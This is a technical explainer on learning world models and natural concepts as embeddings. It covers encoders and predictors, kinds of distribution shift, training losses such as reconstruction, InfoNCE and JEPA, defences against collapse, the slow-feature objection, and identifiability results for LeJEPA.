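# Learning world models and natural concepts as embeddings for robust machine learning

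## World models, concepts and robustness: the terms and the argument

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input such as a photograph, a video clip or a sentence. Networks can learn to compute embeddings from unlabelled data. Some researchers argue that, with the right training, these numbers describe the objects in a scene and how they behave, so decisions based on them remain reliable when the raw input changes. For example, a robot trained under one set of lamps would keep working under another. Current systems often lack this robustness. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, note that small changes in the test environment can substantially degrade even high-capacity models of this type.

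### The parts of a world model

Picture a camera above a table on which a robot arm pushes a block. (Researchers often use a simulated relative of this task, PushT, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block while a second T stays fixed.) One colour frame of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers. The encoder is the network that turns the frame into an embedding, which can be far shorter: Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used 32 numbers per frame for a car-racing game. All the vectors an encoder can produce make up its embedding space. The predictor is a network that takes the current embedding and the arm's next action and outputs an estimate of the next embedding. With $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $E$ for the encoder and $P$ for the predictor:

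$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t).$$

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open software platform for this research, defines a world model as essentially this pair.

To control the arm, someone supplies a picture of the block in its goal position. A planner encodes that picture, runs the predictor forward on candidate action sequences, and looks for the sequence whose predicted embeddings come closest to the goal's, usually by squared distance. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new frame, and the search starts again. Because the planner compares embeddings rather than pixels, its success depends on whether distance between embeddings tracks distance between states of the table.

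A frame depends on latent factors, which are quantities the camera does not record directly, such as the block's position and angle, the arm's position and the lamp's brightness. In a simulator the programmer sets these factors directly, and the platform of Maes and colleagues lets a tester vary colours, sizes and lighting as well as physical quantities such as mass and friction. Mass and friction do not show in a single frame, so an encoder that receives one still image cannot embed them, however well it is trained. The system has to infer them from how the block moves over several frames.

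To check whether an embedding contains a factor, researchers freeze the encoder, so that training no longer changes it, and fit a linear probe. For the block's horizontal position, they find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring $w \cdot z + b$ as close as possible to the true value, where $z$ is the embedding. If the fit holds on new frames, this formula can recover the position from the embedding, although the planner may not use it. If the probe fails, the embedding may still contain the position in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

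A natural concept is a category that follows the structure of the world, so different learners tend to find it and can use it to make inferences about new cases. "Block" is a natural concept because all the parts of a block move together when the arm pushes one of them. The category "everything in the frame darker than mid-grey" groups the block's shadow with a coffee stain, and nothing learned about one applies to the other, so it isn't a natural concept.

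### Two meanings of "world model"

The term "world model" has a narrow use and a broad one. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), places the narrow use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. There, a world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, often with a second function that predicts the reward. In the broad use, a world model is a general-purpose simulator, and discussion of this use extends to video generators. One of these, OpenAI's Sora, set off a debate over whether such a system has a world model at all.

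Given a push to the right on the block on the table, a state predictor outputs a new embedding, which a controller can use but a person cannot read. A video simulator outputs the next frames, including wood grain and shadows. People can check those frames, but the simulator uses capacity on grain that no controller needs, and a clip can look right even when the block slides too far. Some systems, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's, do both by predicting embeddings and using a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into pictures.

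Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that the literature uses "world model" inconsistently. The tutorial also describes an even looser sense, an "implicit" world model, in which internal representations capture predictive regularities without a separate function that can be run forward. In the sections below, "world model" means an encoder plus a predictor, except where a source uses it differently.

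### Four ways the input can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a system was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. The term covers changes that call for quite different responses.

| Change | On the table | What a good embedding should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New environment | A heavier block, a new block shape, a wall across the table | Register the difference, so that predictions can follow it |
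| Corruption | Blur, sensor noise, dim light, a hand in front of the lens | Stay near the clean embedding, as far as the damaged frame permits |
| Harmless change of appearance | Someone repaints the table | Stay the same in everything that bears on the task |
| Adversarial perturbation | Someone alters pixels slightly, choosing each alteration to make the arm miss | Stay the same |

Researchers do not always distinguish corruption from recolouring. Wang and colleagues group blur, noise and darkness with recolourings of the block under "visual shifts", and so does *Stuck in Place* (2026), which tests planners on clean PushT frames and on frames with blur, darkening, 1% salt-and-pepper noise (scattered pixels turned black or white) or red objects. An average over that group combines the results for corruption and recolouring.

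Success does not carry over partly because different changes break different parts of the model. Wang and colleagues point out that noise or new lighting can disrupt the encoder, while new friction or mass can disrupt the predictor. Results differ even within one row of the table. Without any adaptation, their model did well in a simulated maze when the agent's mass fell to a fifth or the damping rose twentyfold, possibly because it could infer the new physics from the three frames of history it received. Its success dropped substantially on block shapes absent from its training.

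Another reason is that what helps against one change can hurt against another. An encoder that discards colour will cope with a repainted table, but it will lose the easiest way to tell a grey block from a green marker of the same shape. Conversely, a model that uses colour can have trouble when the colour changes. When Wang and colleagues let their model adjust itself during the task, its performance improved clearly under blur, noise and darkness, but only modestly after they had painted the movable T or the fixed T red. They suspect that the model relied on colour to tell the two apart, in which case the harm from recolouring would depend on what the model used colour for.

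Background changes come closer to the pure case. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) varies the colour of a maze's background, adds gradients and puts a stray dot outside the walls, without changing the layout or the physics. In its sample runs, DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder, fails when these changes are strong, while a modified version reaches the same target from the same start. However, training had already randomised backgrounds in these ways, and learning to ignore backgrounds doesn't teach a planner how to handle a change in physics, such as a heavier block.

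Repainting the table leaves every relevant fact visible, but corruption can destroy information. If a hand covers the block, no encoder can recover the block's angle from that frame, so the system must use earlier frames or act while uncertain of the angle.

A corruption test usually reports an average over random noise, while an adversarial test looks for the worst result among all changes below some size. Suppose a decision rests on a weighted sum of 120,000 pixel values, with weights of equal magnitude, and every pixel may move up or down by the same tiny amount. Random moves mostly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels and is about 346 times the effect of a single move. An attacker who picks the direction of every move can make all 120,000 effects add up, which shifts the sum about 346 times as far as random moves typically do. A system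 can therefore pass nearly every random test and still fail every adversarial one. A guarantee against tiny changes also does not cover large ones, such as a repainted table, which alters thousands of pixels by a great deal. Wang and colleagues include no adversarial test in their list of shifts, so their gains under noise do not show whether their system resists adversarial perturbations.

### The argument in four premises

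The case for robust embeddings comes down to a chain of claims.

1. A few stable factors produce the observations.
2. Predicting observations forces an encoder to represent those factors.
3. Concepts then become simple shapes or directions in the embedding space.
4. Decisions made on those concepts survive changes in the input.

The claim about factors looks safe for the table scene. Three numbers fix the block's position and angle, a few more fix the arm and the light, and together they determine most of the variation in the 120,000 pixel values. The claim is less obvious outdoors. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) itself lists things that can't be predicted in detail, including leaves moving in the wind, ripples on a pond and the texture of a carpet. He proposes that an encoder can drop such details and keep what is predictable and relevant. But he also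 says that relevance depends on the task, and an encoder trained once, before anyone has set a task, can only select details by how predictable they are. This matters for the colour of the fixed T, for example.

The claim about prediction is intuitive, because nobody can say where the block will be after a push without knowing where it was, how it was turned and where the arm made contact. LeCun gives a similar argument from human vision. The view shifts when we move our heads, and the best explanation is that every point in the scene has a distance from us, so representing depth should help a learner predict the shift. But a model can reduce prediction error without learning such properties. An encoder that gives every frame the same embedding makes future embeddings trivial to predict, a failure called collapse, which training objectives have to rule out. The predictor can also rely on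 a shadow that happened to move with the block in every training video. Maes and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks often test close to the training conditions, which makes it hard to tell a model that has learned reusable dynamics from one that exploits such correlations.

The third claim is about how the encoder arranges information in the embedding space. For example, frames in which the arm touches the block might fill one compact region, and sliding the block to the right might move the embedding along one direction, wherever the block starts. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on this kind of geometry. The arrangement matters because a simple region is easy to learn from a few examples. An embedding can contain the information without arranging it this simply, as the limits of linear probes show.

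The final step can be put exactly. Write the observation as $o = g(s, n)$, where $s$ stands for the factors that matter to the decision, $n$ for everything else, such as table colour and noise, and $g$ for the process that turns them into a frame. If the encoder satisfies

$$E(g(s, n)) = h(s) \quad \text{for every } n,$$

so that the embedding depends on $s$ alone, then any decision computed from the embedding is the same for every $n$. As mathematics this is beyond dispute. The trouble lies in "for every $n$". Training data contain some table colours and some kinds of noise, and nothing in the training objective directly fixes what the encoder does with the rest. The equation also offers no help when the physics changes, since the predictor then needs new rules.

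Each premise depends on the ones before it, so if an early one fails, the argument no longer supports the conclusion that the system will be robust. A system can still become robust another way, for instance by training on many backgrounds, so robustness is only weak evidence that all the premises are true. The following sections test the premises, beginning with how an encoder learns.

### Where the idea comes from and who holds it now

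The idea that similar vectors support sensible generalisation is forty years old. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described networks in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. If such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do, because the two apes have similar patterns and share the altered connections. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it becomes less likely to make that prediction. The paper also noted that this spillover causes interference when the stored items are unrelated. In demonstrations of this kind, the experimenter had usually chosen the patterns. In Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), the network learned them from a set of propositions. Trained on facts about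 two families, one English and one Italian, it made features of the people and their relations explicit.

Ha and Schmidhuber used learned embeddings for control, drawing on a line of papers that began in 1990. They trained an encoder to compress frames of a racing game and a predictor to forecast the next embedding, using 10,000 runs of random driving and no access to the game's reward. A controller with 867 parameters then learned to steer. It averaged 632 points with the encoder alone, varying widely between runs, and 906 with the predictor's internal state added, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. In a second game, they trained the agent entirely inside the model's predictions and transferred the result to the real game. Each race in the first game used a new random track, which is a milder test than new colours or new physics. The encoder also learned by redrawing each frame,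 which trains it to keep detail whether or not the detail matters.

LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which the network predicts the embedding of the missing or future part of the input instead of its pixels. The encoder can therefore omit irrelevant details, such as the roadside trees in a video of a car nearing a fork. LeCun described the proposal in what he called a position paper and claimed no priority for its ideas.

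LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company that develops world models on this plan. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's seed funding at $1.03 billion, found no product as of early June 2026, and called LeCun's case against large language models "an argued thesis, not an industry consensus". Heikkilä and Heaven (2022), in *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI*, had earlier judged that his plan raised as many questions as it answered. Maes and colleagues, including LeCun himself, caution that a model can succeed on standard benchmarks and still get the underlying dynamics fundamentally wrong.

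## How an encoder learns from unlabelled images and video

An encoder that learns from raw video of the table has only the video to learn from, without block positions, object names or rewards. The training program therefore hides part of the video or pairs up related pieces, and the network is trained to recover the hidden part or recognise the pair. A loss function scores each attempt, with lower scores for better attempts. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight in the network and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An embedding can hold only a limited amount of information, and the choice of loss largely determines which latent factors it records.

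### Three training losses

In masked reconstruction, the program blanks out part of a frame, say the patch around the block's right edge, and the encoder receives the rest. A decoder turns the embedding into a guess at the missing pixels. With $H$ for the set of hidden pixels, $o_i$ for a pixel's true value and $\hat o_i$ for the guess, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} (o_i - \hat o_i)^2 .$$

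To fill the patch well, the network has to continue the block's outline, which requires some knowledge of its shape and angle. But the loss weights every hidden pixel equally, so an error in the wood grain increases it as much as an equal error on the block. A world model can apply the same loss to whole future frames by decoding each predicted embedding into an image and comparing that image with the real frame.

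Contrastive learning does without a decoder. The program takes two views of one scene, such as two crops of a photograph or two frames of a clip, and mixes the second view with views of other scenes. InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, turns this into a multiple-choice question about which of $N$ candidates belongs with the first view:

$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j^+)/\tau)} .$$

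Here $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the embeddings of two views of scene $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. If 1,000 candidates are all equally similar to $z_i$, the loss is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. It falls towards zero as the right partner becomes more similar to $z_i$ than the other candidates are. Any feature that distinguishes the partner can lower the loss, so if every clip has its own lamp brightness, brightness alone may be enough.

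Latent prediction compares embeddings too, but asks the network to predict one from another:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad z_t = E(o_t).$$

For a still image there is no action, and the predictor estimates the embedding of a hidden region from the visible part. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) gives the example of a car whose bonnet is visible and whose wheels are hidden. The predictor can't output the right embedding for the wheels unless the embedding of the bonnet records that this is a car. Training also pushes the encoder to leave random fine texture out of the embedding of the wheels, because no context would help to predict it.

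### Collapse and the defences against it

Prediction error alone doesn't limit how much information the encoder discards. If the encoder multiplies every embedding by 0.1 and the predictor shrinks its outputs to match, the squared error drops to a hundredth of its previous value, but the predictions are no more informative. The extreme result is collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get the same embedding, from dimensional collapse, where the embeddings still vary but only within a small subspace, for example when all 192 numbers in an embedding are copies of a single number.

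Reconstruction avoids complete collapse because a decoder can't produce different frames from the same embedding. InfoNCE also avoids it, since a constant encoder can't get its loss below 6.9 in the example above. However, InfoNCE compares every view with every other, so the time and memory these comparisons take grow with the square of the batch size (the number of items the network processes at once).

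Latent prediction needs a separate defence. A common one uses a second copy of the encoder, the teacher, to compute the target. After each training step the program moves the teacher's weights $\xi$ a little towards the encoder's weights $\theta$, and the loss becomes

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta, \qquad L = \lVert P(E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_\xi(y)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the context, $y$ is the target and $m$ is slightly below 1. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ tells gradient descent to treat the target as fixed, so it can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. (The loss in *Social-JEPA* (2026) keeps the stop-gradient but uses a single encoder for both sides.) *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes the result as a moving target that the predictor has to keep chasing, and *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) likewise gives this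 asymmetry between the two sides a central role in preventing collapse.

A constant encoder with a constant teacher still has zero loss, so the teacher changes the path that training takes but does not remove this bad solution. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that such schemes do not in general minimise any well-defined objective. This makes the loss hard to interpret in practice. Balestriero and LeCun note that recent JEPA training losses correlate only weakly with how useful the embeddings are.

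VICReg, a method by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, instead penalises the symptoms of collapse. For a batch of embeddings with $d$ numbers each, it adds two terms to the prediction error:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\!\left(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\right), \qquad L_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 .$$

The variance term penalizes the encoder when any of the numbers barely changes across the batch, where $\gamma$ is the required spread and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. The covariance term penalizes it when two numbers vary together, where $C_{ij}$ is their covariance. Complete collapse raises the variance penalty, and dimensional collapse raises the covariance penalty.

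These penalties can still miss a degenerate arrangement. For example, suppose the first number in a two-number embedding follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second equals the first or its negative with equal probability. Each number then has variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero, even though all the embeddings lie on two lines that form an X.

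SIGReg, the regulariser in LeJEPA, compares the whole shape of a batch of embeddings with an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction, and penalises differences. Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because they proved that, under regularity conditions and for a fixed total variance, it minimises the error of several kinds of probe when nobody knows the task in advance. If the cloud were nearly flat in one direction, a task that depended on that direction would be hard to learn from a few noisy examples.

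Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg tests its shadows. It draws a random direction $u$ of length one and reduces each embedding to a single number, $h_n = u \cdot z_n$. If the cloud is the right Gaussian, these numbers follow a standard bell curve. The Epps–Pulley test measures the departure from that curve:

$$T(h) = N\int \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 w(t)\, dt .$$

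The sum describes the sample by its frequencies $t$, the term $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the value a standard bell curve would give, and $w(t)$ is a weight that shrinks at high frequencies. SIGReg averages $T$ over many directions and adds the average to the loss. With the weight used in the published code, $w(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$, $T$ is about 52 for a batch of 128 embeddings that have all collapsed to zero, and averages about 1 for a true Gaussian sample.

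The X fails this test. Half of its points land exactly on zero when projected onto a diagonal, which cannot happen with a bell curve, even though the variance of the projection is still 1. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction. SIGReg can test only some directions at each step, but it draws new ones each time. In one test, Balestriero and LeCun placed an X in two of 1,024 dimensions and took only 100 samples. Gradient descent with 10 new directions per step spread the X out.

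The full LeJEPA loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$, with $\lambda = 0.05$ as the suggested default. LeJEPA trains without a teacher, predictor or stop-gradient, whereas earlier image methods fell to chance-level accuracy without their teacher and predictor. LeWorldModel applies the same idea to video with actions. It has one loss weight to tune, while its closest predecessor, PLDM, had six in a seven-term loss derived from VICReg. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which the objective recovers the latent factors, which the next section examines.

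### Brightness or ball

None of these defences determines which information the embedding should hold. Suppose each frame has 1,000 pixels, and the encoder may keep only one number, from which a linear decoder reconstructs the frame. Two independent factors change the pixels. A lamp's brightness changes 990 background pixels together, with a variance of 0.04 each and 39.6 in total. A ball changes the other 10 pixels together, with a variance of 1 each and 10 in total.

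An encoder trained by reconstruction keeps the brightness rather than the ball, because that leaves only the ball's variance of 10 unexplained, while keeping the ball would leave 39.6. Each ball pixel varies 25 times as much as a background pixel, but there are too few ball pixels for their total variance to be larger. Masking doesn't help here, because the visible background reveals the brightness of the hidden background.

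Under latent prediction, the anti-collapse term holds the variance of the embedding at about 1 whichever factor it records, so the encoder gains nothing from choosing a factor that covers 990 pixels. The loss depends instead on how well the embedding's current value predicts its next one. If successive values have correlation $\rho$, the best linear prediction leaves a squared error of $1-\rho^2$. If the ball has a correlation of 0.95, the error is about 0.10. Brightness redrawn every frame has a correlation of 0 and an error of 1. Brightness that stays constant through each clip, but differs between clips, has a correlation of 1 and no error.

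| Training loss | Error if the encoder keeps brightness | Error if it keeps the ball | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | 10 | 39.6 | Brightness |
| Latent prediction, brightness redrawn every frame | 1 | 0.10 | Ball |
| Latent prediction, brightness constant within a clip | 0 | 0.10 | Brightness |

If the action predicted the ball perfectly, the ball's prediction error would also be zero and the loss would not favour either factor. InfoNCE has the same weakness when it pairs frames from one clip, because constant brightness identifies the clip.

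The redrawn lamp is the favourable case for latent prediction and resembles LeCun's examples of leaves and ripples. A real lamp, a painted wall or a smudge on the lens behaves more like the constant lamp.

### The slow-feature objection

Sobal, LeCun and colleagues (2022) made this problem precise in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They consider videos with a background of Gaussian noise that stays fixed within each video, and an encoder that copies some of that noise. The next embedding equals the current one, so a predictor that outputs its input has no error. The noise differs between videos, which satisfies the variance penalty, and its values are independent, which satisfies the covariance penalty. Every term of the VICReg loss is zero, though the embedding contains nothing about the objects in the scene. SIGReg would not penalize this encoder either,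 since copied Gaussian noise of variance 1 has the distribution that minimizes the SIGReg penalty.

To test whether training leads to this result, they used 17-frame videos in which actions moved a single dot. The background was either random noise or a photograph, and it either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a video. After training the models on a million sequences, they fitted a linear probe for the dot's position. With changing backgrounds, the JEPA models matched or beat reconstruction, with less tuning needed as the noise grew. With fixed backgrounds, the JEPA models failed even when tuned for each noise level, while reconstruction did well until the background became much brighter than in the basic setting. Replacing the noise with a second, stationary dot caused a similar drop.

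Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy example. They suspected that a model trained on dashcam footage might attend to easily predicted clouds at the expense of other traffic. Later evidence from games is consistent with this. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel on a game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. On their measure, where lower is better, it scored 0.005 for the sky and 0.017 for the hearts, but 0.856 for the cacti and 0.995 for the dinosaur. The Random baseline did better on the dinosaur, at 0.631. Their modified version, MotionJEPA, reduced the dinosaur score to 0.051, so the information could be learned.

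"Slow" is not quite the right word for what survives. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that latent prediction selects features as a set. Write $Y_t(S)$ for the values at time $t$ of the features in a set $S$. Among the sets that fit the embedding's capacity, an ideally trained encoder picks one that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the mutual information between present and future values, meaning how much knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. A traffic light that changes at random is a poor predictor of itself, but it helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. It can therefore earn a place in the embedding alongside the cyclist.

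Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of a two-colour light and two pictures. At every step the program replaced one of the pictures, and with probability $q$ the light's current colour decided which. The embedding had only three numbers, so it couldn't hold everything. As $q$ rose, probes read the light's colour more accurately, even though its next colour was always random. This weakens the claim that latent prediction discards whatever it can't forecast. An encoder may still keep the constant lamp instead of the ball, because a fixed background predicts itself completely and adds no uncertainty to the set of features. They also point out that speed is relative to the prediction step, so an encoder may keep a feature at one frame rate and drop it at another.

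### Losing the effects of actions

For planning, the worst thing a model can leave out is the effect of the agent's own actions. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose embeddings are varied and high-dimensional, but whose predictions barely differ between two actions with different physical results. If pushing left and pushing right lead to nearly the same predicted embedding, the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

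VICReg and SIGReg can't detect this loss of information because they examine the embeddings in a batch without considering which action led from one to the next. The embeddings of a hundred photographs of differently lit tables can be well spread out even if the encoder ignores the block. Prediction error gives only weak protection, since encoding persistent visual features lowers it directly, while the effect of an action depends on both the action and the state and is harder to learn.

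In Levy and colleagues' theory, giving the predictor the action makes the features it affects easier to predict, and so more likely to be kept. But in the example above, knowing the action can at best reduce the ball's error to zero, the same as the constant lamp's. Levy and colleagues tested the idea with a picture in place of the action and left real actions to later work.

The repair by Qiao and colleagues adds a small network that predicts the action from the current embedding and the change to the next one. It can't succeed if the embeddings don't capture the action's effect. A second stage of training adds mild noise to the input and keeps the action loss, so that the encoder can't make noisy and clean frames agree by discarding information about the dynamics. In TwoRoom, a simulated task of moving between two rooms, they ranked candidate actions by the size of their predicted effects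 and measured how far the model's top choice fell short of the action with the largest real effect. Under noise, this shortfall was 0.162 of the largest effect for LeWorldModel, 0.088 after the first stage and 0.069 after both. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used the action loss without adding noise.

Sobal and colleagues had already found that predicting actions makes the encoder represent the moving dot against every background. They also found that, used on its own, this method learns only what the agent controls, and it failed when they added dots that the agent did not move. On the table, it would preserve the arm and the block it pushes, but it gives the encoder no reason to preserve the stationary T that marks the goal. Qiao and colleagues keep the prediction loss and SIGReg alongside the action loss, so the encoder can also represent objects the agent does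 not control, though it is not guaranteed to.

### Whether to keep the detail

Defenders of generative models, which predict the observation itself, reply that nobody knows at training time which details a later task will need. If the encoder discards the coffee stain, a robot sent to clean the table can't find the stain from the embedding, however well the predictor works. Levy and colleagues agree that features missing from the embedding cannot inform planning. A decoder at least pushes the encoder to keep the information needed to reconstruct the frame.

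The reply is strongest when the embedding is large. When its size is tightly limited, reconstruction also drops details that cover few pixels, which is how the ball disappeared behind the lamp. A designer who knows part of what a task will need can use a hybrid. Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one picture in a collage and found that the embedding could also learn to represent a second picture that the first helped to predict, at the expense of unrelated ones. They ran that experiment with a single random seed.

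Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, put the choice between embeddings and inputs in terms of two errors. They build a matrix that records, for a given action $a$, how often each observation leads to each other one. They then show that a version of latent prediction amounts to approximating this matrix with only $k$ components, where $k$ is the size of the embedding. With $\sigma_i(a)$ for the matrix's singular values, which rank its components by strength, the best possible approximation leaves an error of

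$$\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2(a).$$

A larger embedding lowers this approximation error but raises the sample error, because the network has more to estimate from the same finite data. Predicting the input itself is the extreme case, with no approximation error and potentially the largest sample error. Cui and colleagues conclude that predicting embeddings helps most when a moderate number of dimensions can represent the dynamics needed for a task. They also say that compression may discard information about the effects of actions.

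The theory gives an upper limit on how far a plan falls short of the best one, and this limit grows with the number of steps planned. It does not prove that one kind of model will beat the other, because the actual error may be far below the limit. The proof replaces SIGReg with a contrastive-style term that is easier to analyse, and for plans of several steps it assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes.

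Cui and colleagues compared the two targets in a simulation where a planner steered a point to a goal. The observations mixed useful features with irrelevant ones and random noise, and both models used the same kind of network. The models did about equally well on short, easy tasks. With more noise and longer plans, the one that predicted embeddings did better, most clearly when reaching the goal took about 25 planning steps. The noise in this test was unpredictable, like the lamp that is redrawn every frame. A constant background would have singular values of 1, the largest possible, so by the same formula a small embedding would keep it first.

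## When training recovers the factors behind the data

An encoder can reach zero prediction error by recording a lamp that never changes and omitting the ball, so low error does not show that it has recorded what is in a scene. A proof of identifiability would be stronger evidence, because it establishes that any optimal solution of a training objective recovers the true latent factors, up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation. Such a proof always rests on assumptions about the world as well as the loss, and for latent prediction these assumptions are strict.

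### Why independence is not enough

Suppose only the block's horizontal position and the lamp's brightness vary. They are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Many wrong encoders also produce two independent outputs, so requiring independence is not enough to find the right one.

If we plot position against brightness for many frames, the points form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. If we then rotate each point about the centre by an angle of $\pi$ times its distance, every ring of points turns as a whole and the cloud keeps the same shape. The two new coordinates are still independent and each still follows a bell curve, but neither is a useful measure of position or brightness. For example, when brightness is zero, block positions of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give a first coordinate of 0, −1, 0 and 2.

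Nothing in a set of unrelated frames distinguishes the twisted encoder from the right one. Giving the factors another continuous distribution doesn't help, because one can reshape each factor into a bell curve, apply the twist and reshape the results back. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that, in general, independent factors can't be recovered from a nonlinear mixture without further assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) examined the same problem in modern networks.

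### What time, paired views and interventions add

Video provides more information than an unordered set of frames, because the block moves only a little from one frame to the next. If two successive points differ by 0.25 in their distance from the centre, the twist rotates them by angles that differ by 45 degrees. The twist therefore tends to move successive embeddings apart, and a loss that penalises such jumps can rule it out.

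Slow feature analysis, an older method, uses time in this way. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott showed in 2014 that it can extract independent factors one at a time, slowest first, provided they change at different speeds. The procedure has to remove every nonlinear function of one factor before extracting the next. Errors build up with each factor, and in practice the method has handled about six at most.

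Paired views help in a different way. Two photographs of the same block under different lamps share the block's position, so any difference between them must come from the lamp. An intervention changes a chosen factor, for example by moving the block while the lamp stays fixed. Other proofs assume limits on how the factors produce the image. Unlike latent prediction, nearly all of these approaches also tie the factors to the data through reconstruction or an explicit probability model of the observations, as Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) observe in *DSReg*.

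### A world of drifting Gaussian factors

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, offers what they present as the first identifiability result for JEPAs. In their setting, $N$ latent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ produce each observation through an unknown process $g$, which may be very nonlinear. Training uses pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, with factors $z$ and $z'$. The world has to meet three conditions:

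- **Independence.** The factors are independent of one another, and each changes without regard to the rest.
- **Stationarity.** Both members of a pair have the same distribution.
- **Additive noise.** Each factor follows $z'_i = m_i(z_i) + \eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ does not depend on $z_i$.

The main positive result needs a narrower world, in which every factor follows a standard bell curve and drifts according to

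$$z_i' = \rho\, z_i + \left(1-\rho^2\right)^{1/2} e_i .$$

Each factor keeps a fraction $\rho$ (between 0 and 1) of its value and gains fresh noise $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e_i$, with each $e_i$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The factor's variance therefore stays at $\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2) = 1$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between its values in the two observations. The same $\rho$ applies to every factor, which matters a good deal.

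Let $h$ stand for the whole route from the factors through the image to the embedding, which has $N$ numbers. LeJEPA's training then becomes

$$\min_h\ L(h) = \mathbb E\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal N(0, I_N).$$

The first part, called alignment, pulls the two embeddings of a pair together. The constraint holds when SIGReg has fully succeeded. A feature with variance 1 and correlation $c$ across the pair has an alignment loss of $2 - 2c$, so training amounts to finding the features that correlate best across the pair.

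### Why nonlinear features lose

Take the square of a factor, shifted to have mean zero. Given the current value $z$, the expected next value is

$$\mathbb E[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2 (z^2 - 1).$$

The squared feature keeps a correlation of only $\rho^2$, while the factor itself keeps $\rho$. The same pattern holds for the whole family of Hermite polynomials, which begins $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$. A polynomial of degree $d$ keeps a correlation of $\rho^d$. For bell-shaped factors these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, both within an observation and across the pair, and any feature with finite variance is a sum of them. (Products such as $z_1 z_2$ count by their total degree.) If a share $w_d$ of a feature's variance has degree $d$, its correlation is

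$$c = w_1 \rho + w_2 \rho^2 + w_3 \rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho ,$$

with equality only when $w_1 = 1$. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation and raises the loss.

This gives the first theorem. In the Gaussian world,

$$L(h) \ge 2(1-\rho)N, \quad \text{with equality if and only if } h(z) = Qz,$$

where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation with or without a reflection. At the optimum, the embedding also drifts by the same rule as the factors. The twisted encoder is nonlinear, so it can't be optimal. The proof doesn't even use the full Gaussian constraint on the embedding. It is enough that the numbers in the embedding are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a condition called whitening, which VICReg's penalties also aim for. The X-shaped arrangement that those penalties miss fails here on alignment.

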